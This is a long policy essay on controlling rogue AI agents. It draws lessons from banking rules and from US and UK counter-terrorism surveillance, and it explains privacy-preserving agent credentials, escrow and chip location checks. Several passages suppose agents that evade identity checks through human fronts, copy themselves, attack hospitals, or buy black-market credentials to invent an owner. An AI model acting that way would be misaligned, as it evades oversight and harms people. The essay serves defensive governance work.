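Other parts of the comparison favour controls on computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply more than half of the world's rented cloud infrastructure, whereas FinCEN deals with about 335,000 businesses. Supervising a few large firms would cost much less, but it would give those firms and their regulator more power over each customer. Smaller hosts would be the weak point, as money-transfer firms have been. Judge and Kashyap report that the IRS supervises money-transfer firms far less effectively than bank regulators supervise banks.

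A money launderer can often show a genuine passport and a properly registered company, so the bank has to judge whether the money is dirty, which is difficult. A rogue agent with no owner has no lawful identity to present, so identity checks could achieve more against such agents than they have against launderers, with much less monitoring afterwards.

That advantage disappears if the agent finds a human front, as launderers do with "money mules", or impersonates a person on a video call. FinCEN warned banks about fraud with faked video and images in November 2024, and AI has become much more capable since then. Companies are also easier to use as fronts now that the United States has relaxed its rules on reporting ownership. A person acting for an agent can set up a company without telling the federal government who controls it, so the cloud company would have to find out for itself.

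An agent remains vulnerable in a way that a launderer may not, because it has to keep paying for servers, whereas the owner of dirty money can spend it freely once it has passed for clean. A host that discovers a false identity in the third month can still shut that copy down. Speed matters more here than the number of reports. When victims of online fraud alert FinCEN's rapid response programme, it works with foreign agencies to stop the money. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims reported $362.6 million in losses and the programme's partners froze $182.2 million, about half. The programme acts on complaints about particular payments and does not require a report on every customer. A similar service could let a bank or hospital under attack from a rogue agent reach the agent's host within hours.

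## How counter-terrorism surveillance grew and when it was cut back

Bank reporting rules grew over half a century, mostly in public. After September 2001, governments expanded counter-terrorism surveillance much faster and partly in secret. They have since cut some of it back, so this history is a test of the claim that emergency powers spread and never go away.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known version of that claim in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government. In a war or a depression, the public demands action and the government takes new powers. When the crisis ends it gives some of them up, but it keeps more than it would have had without the crisis:

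P_trend < P_after < P_peak

P_peak is the extent of the government's power at the height of the crisis, P_after is its extent once the crisis is over, and P_trend is what it would have been by then without the crisis. Higgs thought the gap between P_after and P_trend persists because people who benefit from a new power defend it, courts treat it as a precedent, and the public gets used to it. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the First World War, and President Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close the banks in peacetime.

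The thesis is hard to refute, because nobody can observe P_trend and any partial retreat fits the pattern. The cases below are better evidence of how much power governments give back, and why.

### Bulk telephone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain a secret court order for "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the government used it to collect records of a large share of Americans' phone calls. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not its content. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting such records since late 2001 on the president's authority alone.

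The legal theory depended on the word "relevant". Government lawyers argued that every record was relevant because the full set included terrorists' calls and analysts needed all of it to find them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and at that time normally heard only the government's side, accepted this argument and renewed its approval about every 90 days.

Analysts started from a suspicious phone number and could follow its contacts for three steps. If each number had 100 contacts, with no overlap, three steps would reach about a million numbers (100 × 100 × 100). Real contact lists overlap, so the total would be lower, but one suspect could still expose many people.

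The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published a court order that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. Three months earlier the Director of National Intelligence had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency, then examined the programme. Its task is to ensure that the government balances counter-terrorism with civil liberties, according to its chairman's testimony in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) quotes the board's finding that the programme had "not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or terrorist plots". A majority of the board also concluded that section 215 did not permit the programme. But the board could only give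 advice, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) pointed out that a year later the board still listed its first recommendation, to end the programme, as "not implemented".

The deadlock broke in 2015, after a federal appeals court held in May that section 215 did not authorise bulk collection and the section expired on 1 June. On 2 June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which revived section 215 but ended bulk collection under it. Phone companies would keep the records, and the government could request records within two steps of a particular suspect.

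Under the replacement system, orders covering 11 targets still brought in more than 434 million records in 2018, many of them duplicates. That year the NSA deleted everything it had collected under the system, because companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system in early 2019. The oversight board later reported that the system had cost about $100 million over four years and produced two reports with information the FBI did not already have. Section 215 expired in March 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal.

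The bulk programme has ended, but the government still has an older, narrower power to demand some business records. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, counts 268,369 communication identifiers, such as phone numbers, in the information collected this way in 2025, up from 63,260 in 2024.

### Delayed-notice warrants

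Police who search a home normally have to tell the owner at the time. Section 213 of the Patriot Act let judges postpone that notice, so agents could search a house secretly and inform the owner weeks later. Some courts had already allowed this, but the Act put it into federal law.

Officials presented sneak-and-peek warrants as a tool against terrorism. Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* reports that only 51 of 11,129 requests in 2013, about 0.5%, concerned terrorism. Almost all the others were for drug investigations, according to an EFF analysis that Common Dreams (2014) describes.

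The pattern has continued. According to the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*, federal courts received 16,987 requests for these warrants in the year to September 2023 and denied 73. Drugs accounted for 72% of the warrants, fraud for 6% and weapons for 5%, leaving about 17% for all other offences, including terrorism.

The law allowed these other uses from the start, as it did for the Patriot Act's power to question banks about suspects. Secret searches may be useful in drug cases, but legislators never had to decide whether to approve them for those cases alone.

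Section 213 also had no sunset clause, which makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Sixteen other surveillance provisions of the Act had one, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of those permanent. That year it also limited the first delay under section 213 to 30 days, normally, and, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report* explains, required yearly counts of the power's use to be published. The counts show how far that use has drifted from the original justification, but Congress has not narrowed the power in response.

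### How section 702 works

Surveillance under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also began as a secret programme. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) traces it to an order that President Bush issued after the September 2001 attacks. Congress gave similar surveillance a temporary legal basis in 2007 and passed section 702 the next year.

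Each year the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence ask the surveillance court to approve broad categories of foreign intelligence, along with rules for collecting and searching it. The NSA or the FBI then chooses individual targets without a judge's approval. It selects foreigners abroad who are likely to have such information and enters their phone numbers or email addresses. American communications companies must hand over the messages for those numbers and addresses.

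If an American emails a target, the agencies collect that email too. The FBI receives the messages from about 3% of targets and may later search them without a warrant, using an American's name or phone number. *Section 702*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, defends these searches by comparing the messages to tax returns, which an investigator can get from the tax agency because the government already lawfully holds them. But in February 2025 a federal trial court in New York became the first court to find that such searches require a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress. The case is on appeal.

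The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group critical of the surveillance, lists baseless FBI searches for protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Section 702 itself did not allow the government to target any of these people.

### The fall in FBI searches

| Year | FBI search terms for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3.4 million |
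| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2021 figure exaggerates the fall. It includes repeated searches, which the later figures leave out, and most of it came from a few huge batches that one user ran to look for victims of a Russian cyber threat. From 2022 to 2025, when the counts are comparable, searches still fell by 94%. (Each of those years runs from December to November.)

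Until the summer of 2021, an FBI employee who searched several databases at once also searched the section 702 data unless they opted out. The FBI then changed the software so that employees had to opt in. It later required written reasons before a search, and in 2024 Congress put these rules into law. Since then, a supervisor or lawyer has had to approve each search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department audits every one. PCLOB staff found that 98.66% of these searches complied with the rules in the first year.

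Justice Department officials suggested that paperwork, constant audits and fear of punishment might be discouraging the FBI from making searches it ought to make. Nobody has studied this systematically, so it's unclear how many of the searches that stopped were improper and how many were useful.

Other evidence is less reassuring. The rise in 2025, which ODNI describes as slight, was 34%. Searches connected with politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects rose from 227 to 839. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. The Justice Department's inspector general found great improvement but could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past", according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

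While the FBI searched less, the programme grew. The number of foreign targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. The 2024 law that restricted FBI searches also let agencies use section 702 against drug trafficking and to vet foreign travellers, and it required more types of companies to help. The government told the board it has applied the wider definition narrowly. In February 2025 the surveillance court rejected the first application to collect information on drugs because the rules did not protect Americans explicitly enough, but approved an amended version in April.

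### Renewals and the 2026 lapse

Congress gave section 702 an expiry date from the start. It renewed the law unchanged in 2012 and with some new restrictions in 2018. In 2024 a House amendment to require warrants for searches about Americans failed on a 212–212 vote, and Congress renewed the law for only two years.

That made April 2026 the next deadline. A five-year renewal and an 18-month one both failed in the House, and Congress extended the law to 30 April (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). That bill did not become law, and the next day Congress passed a second short extension, which cleared the House by 261 votes to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026).

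Another temporary extension failed in June amid opposition from both parties. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the national intelligence office temporarily. Sledge (2026) writes in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support for the law then collapsed. Section 702 lapsed for the first time on 12 June.

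The surveillance has nevertheless continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court approvals remain valid until they expire, even if the law that authorized them is no longer in force. The court reportedly gave its latest yearly approval in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages it wanted from companies in the United States. In 2025 it had 606 targets under such orders and almost 350,000 under section 702, so it would have to drop most of the section 702 targets or find another method. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would bring the programme closer to how it began, when it ran on presidential authority.

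In November intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an effort to add it to the annual defence bill before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Demand Progress and 26 other organisations opposed this in a letter (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

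### Britain's Investigatory Powers Act

An expiry date can help a surveillance power grow, as it did in Britain. In April 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep customers' records. In July the British parliament passed an emergency law in four days to preserve those duties. That law was due to expire at the end of 2016, and was replaced by the broader Investigatory Powers Act, which has no expiry date.

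The Act lets the government order companies to keep records, for up to 12 months, of the internet services each customer connects to. It also gave the intelligence agencies an explicit legal basis for bulk collection, some of which had been secret until Snowden's leaks and the inquiries that followed. As a safeguard, a senior judge must approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has signed them.

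In 2018 the High Court ruled that the Act unlawfully let officials see retained records without independent approval, and for purposes other than fighting serious crime. In response, the government tightened access and set up an independent office to approve most requests, but companies still have to keep the records. In 2024 parliament widened the Act again, making it easier for the agencies to hold some large sets of personal data.

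Britain's Labour government created a national identity register in 2006, partly on counter-terrorism grounds. The coalition formed after the 2010 election abolished it outright and destroyed the data in early 2011. Only about 15,000 people had identity cards, so few agencies or businesses had come to depend on them.

### What made governments retreat

| Cutback | What prompted it | What remained |
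|---|---|---|
| Bulk US phone records, 2015 | Leak, court ruling and expiry date | Requests to phone companies about suspects |
| The replacement phone-records system, 2019–2020 | Few results, high cost and technical errors, then expiry | An older power over some business records |
| FBI searches of section 702 data, 2021–2024 | Court criticism and a renewal deadline | Searches without a warrant |
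| Access to British communications records, 2018 | Court ruling | Retention for up to 12 months |
| British identity register, 2010 | Change of government | Nothing of the register |
| Section 702, 2026 | Expiry date and distrust of the administration | Collection until March 2027 |

The American and British records support a moderate version of Higgs's thesis. Most of these powers shrank without disappearing, but the identity register and bulk collection under section 215 were eliminated, so the claim that powers never fully recede is too strong.

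Poor results mattered most when the agency itself accepted them. The oversight board's finding in 2014 did not end the bulk programme, but the NSA gave up the replacement once it was producing little besides errors. Section 702 is harder to abandon because it produces a lot of intelligence. In 2025, information the NSA collected under it appeared in 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing. That is good evidence that it is valuable for foreign intelligence, but it doesn't show that the FBI needs to search the data for Americans without a warrant.

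Courts could help cut back surveillance only when they heard both sides. The secret court approved the bulk collection of phone records for years, but an appeals court ruled against it after the leak let civil-liberties groups sue. Expiry dates in the laws played a part in four of the six cases, but they worked when something else had already weakened support. Without a leak or a scandal, Congress usually renewed the law.

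### The oversight board since January 2025

In January 2025 President Trump fired the oversight board's three Democratic members. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, and the board needs three members for a quorum. Two of the fired members sued, and a trial judge ruled for them in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. The Supreme Court's later ruling for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes their return unlikely.

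PCLOB published its April 2026 study of section 702 as a staff report because it had no quorum to vote on it. A full board had approved the project in December 2024. The report calls the programme one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and says the 2024 reforms have improved compliance. Both conclusions may be right, but in 2023 a divided board had published its members' disagreements, including a majority view that a court should approve searches for information about Americans. Congress had no comparable debate from the board when it was considering whether to renew the law in 2026.

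In an earlier gap, from early 2008 until 2012, the board had no members at all while the bulk phone programme was running. If the president can dismiss a watchdog's members, or Congress can leave its seats empty, the watchdog is weakest when the government least wants scrutiny.

### Monitoring agents and the people who deal with them

Unlike a terrorist, a rogue AI agent has no rights, but surveillance of it could still intrude on the privacy of people who do. Section 702 rests on the view that foreigners abroad lack the constitutional protection Americans have, yet officials also collect Americans' messages under it. Suppose a rogue agent earns money by running an online counselling service with 10,000 customers. An investigator who copied the agent's messages would also obtain those customers' private conversations. If the law let officials search the messages later by a customer's name,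 they could get around that customer's rights because the original target had none.

On this record, searching for unknown AI agents is harder to justify than watching a known one. Section 702 starts from a particular phone number or email address. Searching everybody's activity for unidentified agents is closer to the bulk phone programme, which failed to find unknown plots. Agents could be easier to detect than terrorists, however, because a working agent has to keep using and paying for servers, while terrorists may make very few calls. Investigators could also do much of the checking by examining servers and payments, without reading anybody's messages.

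The delayed-notice figures suggest that how a new power is used depends more on its wording than on the emergency that prompted it. If a law passed to stop rogue agents let police use the same data for any crime, fraud and drug cases would probably soon outnumber cases about agents. A ban on other uses can have some effect. The 2024 law barred the FBI, with narrow exceptions, from searching section 702 data only for evidence of ordinary crime, and PCLOB found no reports of improper searches of that kind afterwards.

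The analogy is weakest on persistence, because Higgs's thesis is about powers that outlast a crisis, whereas the danger from rogue agents may grow as AI improves. A monitoring power that still existed in 2040 might be a reasonable response to a continuing threat. Judging whether it was would require evidence of how many rogue agents the monitoring had found and what else officials had used it for. In counter-terrorism, the government kept the phone programme's results from the public for years, and counts of delayed-notice warrants were published only after Congress required them.

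## Whether agents can be identified without tracking people

If every AI agent carried a sealed record of who is responsible for it, an investigator could find the person behind a rogue agent without reading anyone's messages. Banks, websites and cloud hosts would check that the record existed, but opening it would require a court order. Cryptographers have been developing the necessary techniques since the 1980s, and most of these techniques work. Someone would still have to issue the records and hold the keys. Also, in December 2026 two AI companies announced that some widely used cryptography is weaker than previously thought.

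### Signatures and selective disclosure

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone can see. The owner's software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. If someone changes even one letter of the message, the check fails. A website can therefore confirm that a request came from a particular agent. But the agent shows the same public key everywhere, so two websites could compare records and track it.

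A credential is a set of statements, such as a person's name, age and address, that an issuer has signed. Selective disclosure lets the holder show some statements and hide the rest. In a common method, the issuer adds a random number to each statement, puts the two through a one-way calculation called a hash, and signs the list of results. The holder reveals one statement and its random number, and the website repeats the calculation and looks for the result in the signed list. The other statements stay hidden, but the issuer's signature is the same each time the holder shows the credential, so it can be used to link those uses to each other.

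### Zero-knowledge proofs and anonymous credentials

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, for example, describes a person who proves they are over 18 without giving their birth date.

Claus Schnorr published one of the simplest such methods in 1989. Suppose Ana has a secret number s and publishes y, the remainder after dividing g^s by a prime number p. If g = 4, p = 23 and s = 3, then y = 18. She can prove that she knows s without revealing it:

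1. Ana picks a random number r, here 5, and sends the remainder of g^r, which is 12.
2. The website replies with a random challenge c, here 4.
3. Ana sends z = r + c × s, which is 5 + 4 × 3 = 17.
4. The website checks that g^z and 12 × y^c leave the same remainder. Both leave 2.

Anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same r could work out s by subtraction, so Ana can't reliably pass without knowing s. The exchange reveals nothing about s to the website, because the website could have faked it by choosing z and c first and then calculating an opening number to fit. Real systems use far larger numbers, and trim z so that its size reveals nothing about s. They are secure only if nobody can calculate s from y.

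An anonymous credential extends this idea. Ana proves that an issuer has signed a credential containing her secret number, but does not show the signature, so nothing in the proof links one use to the next. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this to show that an account belongs to a real person. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential and could not trace its use, even by pooling records with every website that accepted it.

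### Pseudonyms and revocation

Complete anonymity would let one person open a thousand accounts. Adler and colleagues would prevent this with a separate pseudonym for each service:

N = H(s, service)

Ana's pseudonym at each host is a hash of her secret number and the website's name. She always has the same pseudonym at one host, so that host can limit her to three servers or ban her. She has an unrelated pseudonym at another host, and neither host can work out her secret number from her pseudonym.

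A pairwise pseudonymous identifier also gives each business a different label for the same agent. In some designs, a registry assigns the labels and can link them all to that agent.

Revocation, the cancelling of a credential, is harder when the issuer keeps no record of who holds which one. If Ana loses her phone, the issuer cannot tell which credential to cancel. It could publish a list of cancelled credentials and require each holder to prove that theirs is not on it, but it would still need some way to identify the lost one. Short expiry dates remove that need, because a credential that lasts 30 days is useful to a thief for 30 days at most. A one-day credential reduces the risk further, but Ana's phone would have to contact the issuer daily, which might show when she was active.

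### Splitting the power to name someone

Identity escrow lets a third party reveal the person behind a pseudonym, but only under set conditions. Ana's software encrypts her name so that only the third party can read it, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted name is the one the issuer checked. The host can verify the proof without learning her name.

Several custodians can share the power to open it, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 42. Software starts a line at 42, picks a random slope, say 17, and gives three custodians one each of the next three points, 59, 76 and 93. Any two custodians can draw the line and trace it back to 42, but one alone can't, because a line through a single point could start anywhere. Real systems use remainders here too, so that a point's size gives no hint. The secret is normally a decryption key, and each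 custodian performs part of the decryption so that nobody ever holds the whole key.

If each of the three custodians independently had a 5% chance of being corrupt or hacked, the chance that at least two were compromised would be about 0.7%. The risks would be less independent if all three answered to the same government.

### One server rental from start to finish

Suppose Ana runs a translation business and wants an agent to rent a server. The arrangement below combines published techniques, but no public service is known to offer all of it for agents.

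1. Ana shows her passport to a registry. Her phone picks a secret number, and the registry signs it in hidden form together with her name. She then authorises her agent's key to spend up to €200 a month until 31 March.
2. The agent asks a host for a server. The host sends a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old proof. Ana's phone returns a pseudonym for that host, a sealed envelope, and a proof that a registered person authorised this agent and that the envelope contains that person's name.
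3. The agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The hospital traces the attack to the host's network address, and the host shuts down the server and bans the pseudonym. None of this requires Ana's name.
4. A judge orders disclosure. The host hands over the envelope, and two of the three custodians open it.

| Step | Registry learns | Host learns | State learns | Eavesdropper learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
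| Registration | Ana's identity and the date, but not her secret number | Nothing | Nothing, unless it runs the registry or demands its records | That Ana's phone contacted the registry |
| Rental | Nothing | That an accountable person exists, her pseudonym and the agent's spending limit | Nothing, unless it demands the host's records, which do not name her | That a device contacted the host, when, and roughly how much data it sent |
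| Harm | Nothing | Which rental was responsible | The hospital's complaint and the host's records | That the server exchanged data with the hospital |
| Court order | That it must cancel Ana's credential, if the court orders this | That a court wants the envelope | Ana's name and her link to this rental | Nothing more |

The order would not reveal Ana's other rentals. But if police seized her phone and extracted the secret number, they could calculate her pseudonym at every host. They would also have to consider whether someone had hijacked her agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warns that a faulty identification system could lead to false accusations, and says investigators should not treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

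The table leaves out payment. If the agent pays with Ana's bank card, the host may learn her name anyway, and the bank learns about the rental. Ana's network address could also identify her. A private credential therefore achieves little unless the payment and the connection are private too.

### How a registry lookup differs

In the licence-plate scheme of Hadfield and colleagues, hosts query a registry that records each agent's principal. If Ana's agent dealt with 40 businesses a month and each looked it up once, the registry could record 480 dated transactions in a year, all linked to her. A hacker or a government that obtained those records could see which businesses her agent dealt with and when. In the rental above, the registry would hold only her registration.

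Hadfield and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data in escrow, which would limit who could read the record of transactions. The registry could also issue short-lived certificates that hosts check without contacting it. It would then record fewer transactions, but anyone who combined its records with the hosts' could still reconstruct the transactions.

A central registry has practical advantages. Its operator can cancel an identifier at once and, after a serious attack by one agent, could find every other agent that the same person had registered. An investigator using the sealed envelopes would have to obtain them from each host separately.

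| Design | Who can name the principal | What the registry learns from each use | Whether a victim can find someone to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup in a central registry | The registry, or the holder of its escrowed data | Which business asked, and when | Yes |
| Anonymous credential with split escrow | Any two of the three custodians | Nothing | Yes, after a court order |
| Personhood credential without escrow | Nobody | Nothing | Not from the credential |

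Adler and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the last row. A website could suspend the person behind a harmful agent without knowing their name, but a victim would need the name to seek compensation. Suspension may be enough for spam, but it isn't enough for an attack on a hospital.

Other designs put accountability ahead of privacy. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an owner named Alice issues a credential that lets her agent trade up to $50,000 for a fixed period. The credential contains her own digital identifier, so businesses that receive it could recognise her as the same owner even without knowing her legal name.

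### Systems in use

Some commercial agents already sign their requests to websites. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, began recognising "signed agents" in 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was among the first. OpenAI publishes a public key that websites use to check that a request came from its agent, and the signature doesn't identify the customer.

This protects customers from the website but not from the company, which knows whose agent made the request. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could force a company to hand over such records, or that a hacker could steal them. The scheme also does little for people who run their own agents, unless they publish keys that websites have some reason to trust.

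EU law requires each member state to offer people a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A wallet stores official documents on a phone and lets the owner disclose selected facts from them. Under the law, issuers must not be able to track how a wallet is used unless its owner permits it. In 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the planned technology would not meet this requirement, because it relied on ordinary signatures that work like serial numbers. A wallet can use a fresh credential for each website, but the issuer could still recognise its own signature if a website shared it.

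Zero-knowledge proofs could fix this without replacing the documents governments already issue. In 2024 Google researchers Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat reported that they could prove possession of a standard government signature in 60 milliseconds. A full proof from a digital identity document took 1.2 seconds on a phone, which is fast enough for renting a server. With another method, BBS signatures, a proof is only 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden statement, or 432 bytes to hide five.

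The wallets identify people and companies, so an agent would also need proof that its owner had authorised it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes adding such proof to OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it was too early in late 2025 to judge whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

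### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

Personhood credentials rely on AI being unable to pass as a human offline or break advanced cryptography. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI cast doubt on the second of these limits on 5 December 2026, when they reported that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and are withholding their methods. They said that the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the main American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which aims to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

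The companies did not name the weakened algorithms. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of sensitive government systems to move to the post-quantum standards immediately, and to check whether they used any of the older methods it listed. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from that list that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already excluded those curves. He would expect the same list even without a new attack.

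If Valsorda is right, agent identity has a serious problem. Many official credentials use 256-bit curves, and BBS signatures use a related technique, pairing-based cryptography, which is also on the NSA's list. An attacker who calculated an issuer's private key could create credentials for people who do not exist, and custodians who opened the envelope for one of these credentials would find a false name.

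The damage to privacy would depend on the design. A BBS proof by itself hides the holder however much computing power an attacker has, so old proofs would stay anonymous. But some designs calculate pseudonyms on the same curves, and an attacker who recovered Ana's secret number from one pseudonym could find her others. Anyone who broke the method used to seal an envelope could also read it without the custodians, even if a host had stored it for years.

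Replacing ordinary signatures is fairly simple. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, which a website can handle. Anonymous credentials are further behind, because these standards do not include one. Bootle, Lyubashevsky and colleagues described a post-quantum design in 2023 with proofs of a few dozen kilobytes, around a hundred times the size of the BBS example. Its security depends on new mathematical assumptions, which researchers have had less time to attack. A government building a system now could use post-quantum encryption for the envelopes first, since a later upgrade could not protect copies already taken.

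### Refused, stolen and rented credentials

Even with better cryptography, an issuer could refuse to give someone a credential. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document, and warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. If hosts required a credential, people without one could not rent a server, even though nobody was tracking them.

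If there were several competing issuers, being refused by one would be less damaging, but a person could then hold several credentials. With five issuers and a limit of three servers per credential, one person could rent 15 servers from the same host. Adler and colleagues accept a small number of credentials per person as a compromise between preventing abuse and keeping any one issuer from having too much control.

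People could also rent out their credentials. If renting a credential cost $30 a month and each one allowed three servers, it would add $10 a month to the cost of each copy of a rogue agent. That is only 1% more if the copy's server costs $1,000 a month. An issuer could make people confirm regularly that they still held their credentials, but someone paid to lend one could keep confirming it. A court order would then lead to the lender, who might not know what the agent was doing.

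Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that invents its own owner. It buys personhood credentials on the black market and hires people to pass biometric checks for it. The register then shows a verified human owner who does not exist. The agent can do this without breaking any cryptography, as long as it finds people willing to help for money.

### Copies and chains of agents

Software can copy a key as easily as any other file. If ten copies of an agent share one key, their signatures look the same, so investigators cannot tell which copy did the harm. If each copy has its own key, somebody has to record how the copies are related. If an agent makes ten copies of itself and each copy does the same, the original has 1,110 descendants after three generations.

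Chan and colleagues suggest giving each running instance of an agent its own identifier, with links to the instances it came from and those it created. In their example, police investigating scam calls follow these links from the agents that made the calls to the one that launched them. But they admit that a user could break the link by pasting an old conversation into a new session. Detecting that might require the company to compare users' conversations, which would bring back the surveillance that the identifiers were meant to avoid.

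Agents also delegate work to other agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require each agent to pass on no more authority than it received. An agent allowed to spend €200 could let another spend €50, but not €500. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) addresses false records of who delegated work to whom. If only the operator of the agent receiving the work signs the record, a thief who steals that operator's key can claim that an innocent company authorised the work. Requiring the delegating side to sign as well prevents this.

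These chains are still difficult to verify in practice. *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of several agents trace the authority back to a person. Protecting privacy makes verification harder. According to *PCC* (2026), which proposes a post-quantum design, earlier anonymous schemes need more data as the chain gets longer, and can reveal its length and structure to the credential's holder or to an outside service that helps produce the proof.

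### How a law could widen escrow

The custodians' software can check that a court signed an order, but not whether the order is just. A legislature that first allowed disclosure only after serious attacks could later allow it for tax debts or illegal protests, with no change to the cryptography. The new rule could also apply to old envelopes, exposing people who had relied on the original rule.

Custodians could limit this by using a new key every three months and destroying each old one after a year. Nobody could then open an older envelope unless someone had kept a copy of the key or the encryption had failed. Investigators would also lose evidence about any harm discovered after the key was destroyed. Placing custodians in different countries would make it harder for one government to change the rules, but any two of the three could block an urgent request.

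The United States tried split escrow in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, but critics did not regard them as independent because both belonged to the executive branch. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption while bypassing the escrow, and the chip was never widely adopted. An agent scheme would need more independent key holders and an escrow that is harder to bypass.

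### Agents with no principal

An ownerless agent has no owner's name to seal in a credential, so a host that requires a valid credential can refuse it without learning anything about other customers. This is the main advantage of these techniques over pervasive monitoring.

Even where credentials are optional, Adler and colleagues expect trustworthy owners to show them because doing so helps their agents win business. Agents without credentials would then look suspicious, even if an issuer had refused their owners. A host that accepted these agents anyway would have to judge them by how they used its servers.

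## Whether computing can be checked without reading what runs on it

A credential can show that an accountable person rented a server, but not what the server does afterwards. A regulator might also want to know who holds advanced chips, where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether a forbidden model is running on them. Officials could answer the last two questions by reading the code and data on the machines, but doing so would also show them what every customer is doing. Engineers have proposed much less intrusive ways to answer all four questions.

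Hendrycks and colleagues want licences and inspections for advanced chips, which would show who holds the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working, and puts inspections among those that governments could use now. But inspections take a lot of staff and show only what was there on the day of the visit.

### Where a chip is

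A chip could report its position by GPS, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that someone can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment. Timing a reply is harder to fake. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if a chip answers a server in Tokyo within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 km and the chip is at most 500 km away. That rules out Shanghai, which is about 1,750 km from Tokyo. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer than it is.

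IAPS estimates that location checks are precise to between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the method, and that a basic system would cost under $1 million for several years. FAI, a think tank that supports compulsory location checks, gives a median error of about 60 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates a best-case error of about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell most countries apart but not two data centres in the same city.

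The method can still misjudge how far away a chip is. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a regulator who assumed ordinary speeds might take a 5-millisecond reply to mean a distance of 250 km, when a chip on a private, uncongested line could be twice as far away. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China.

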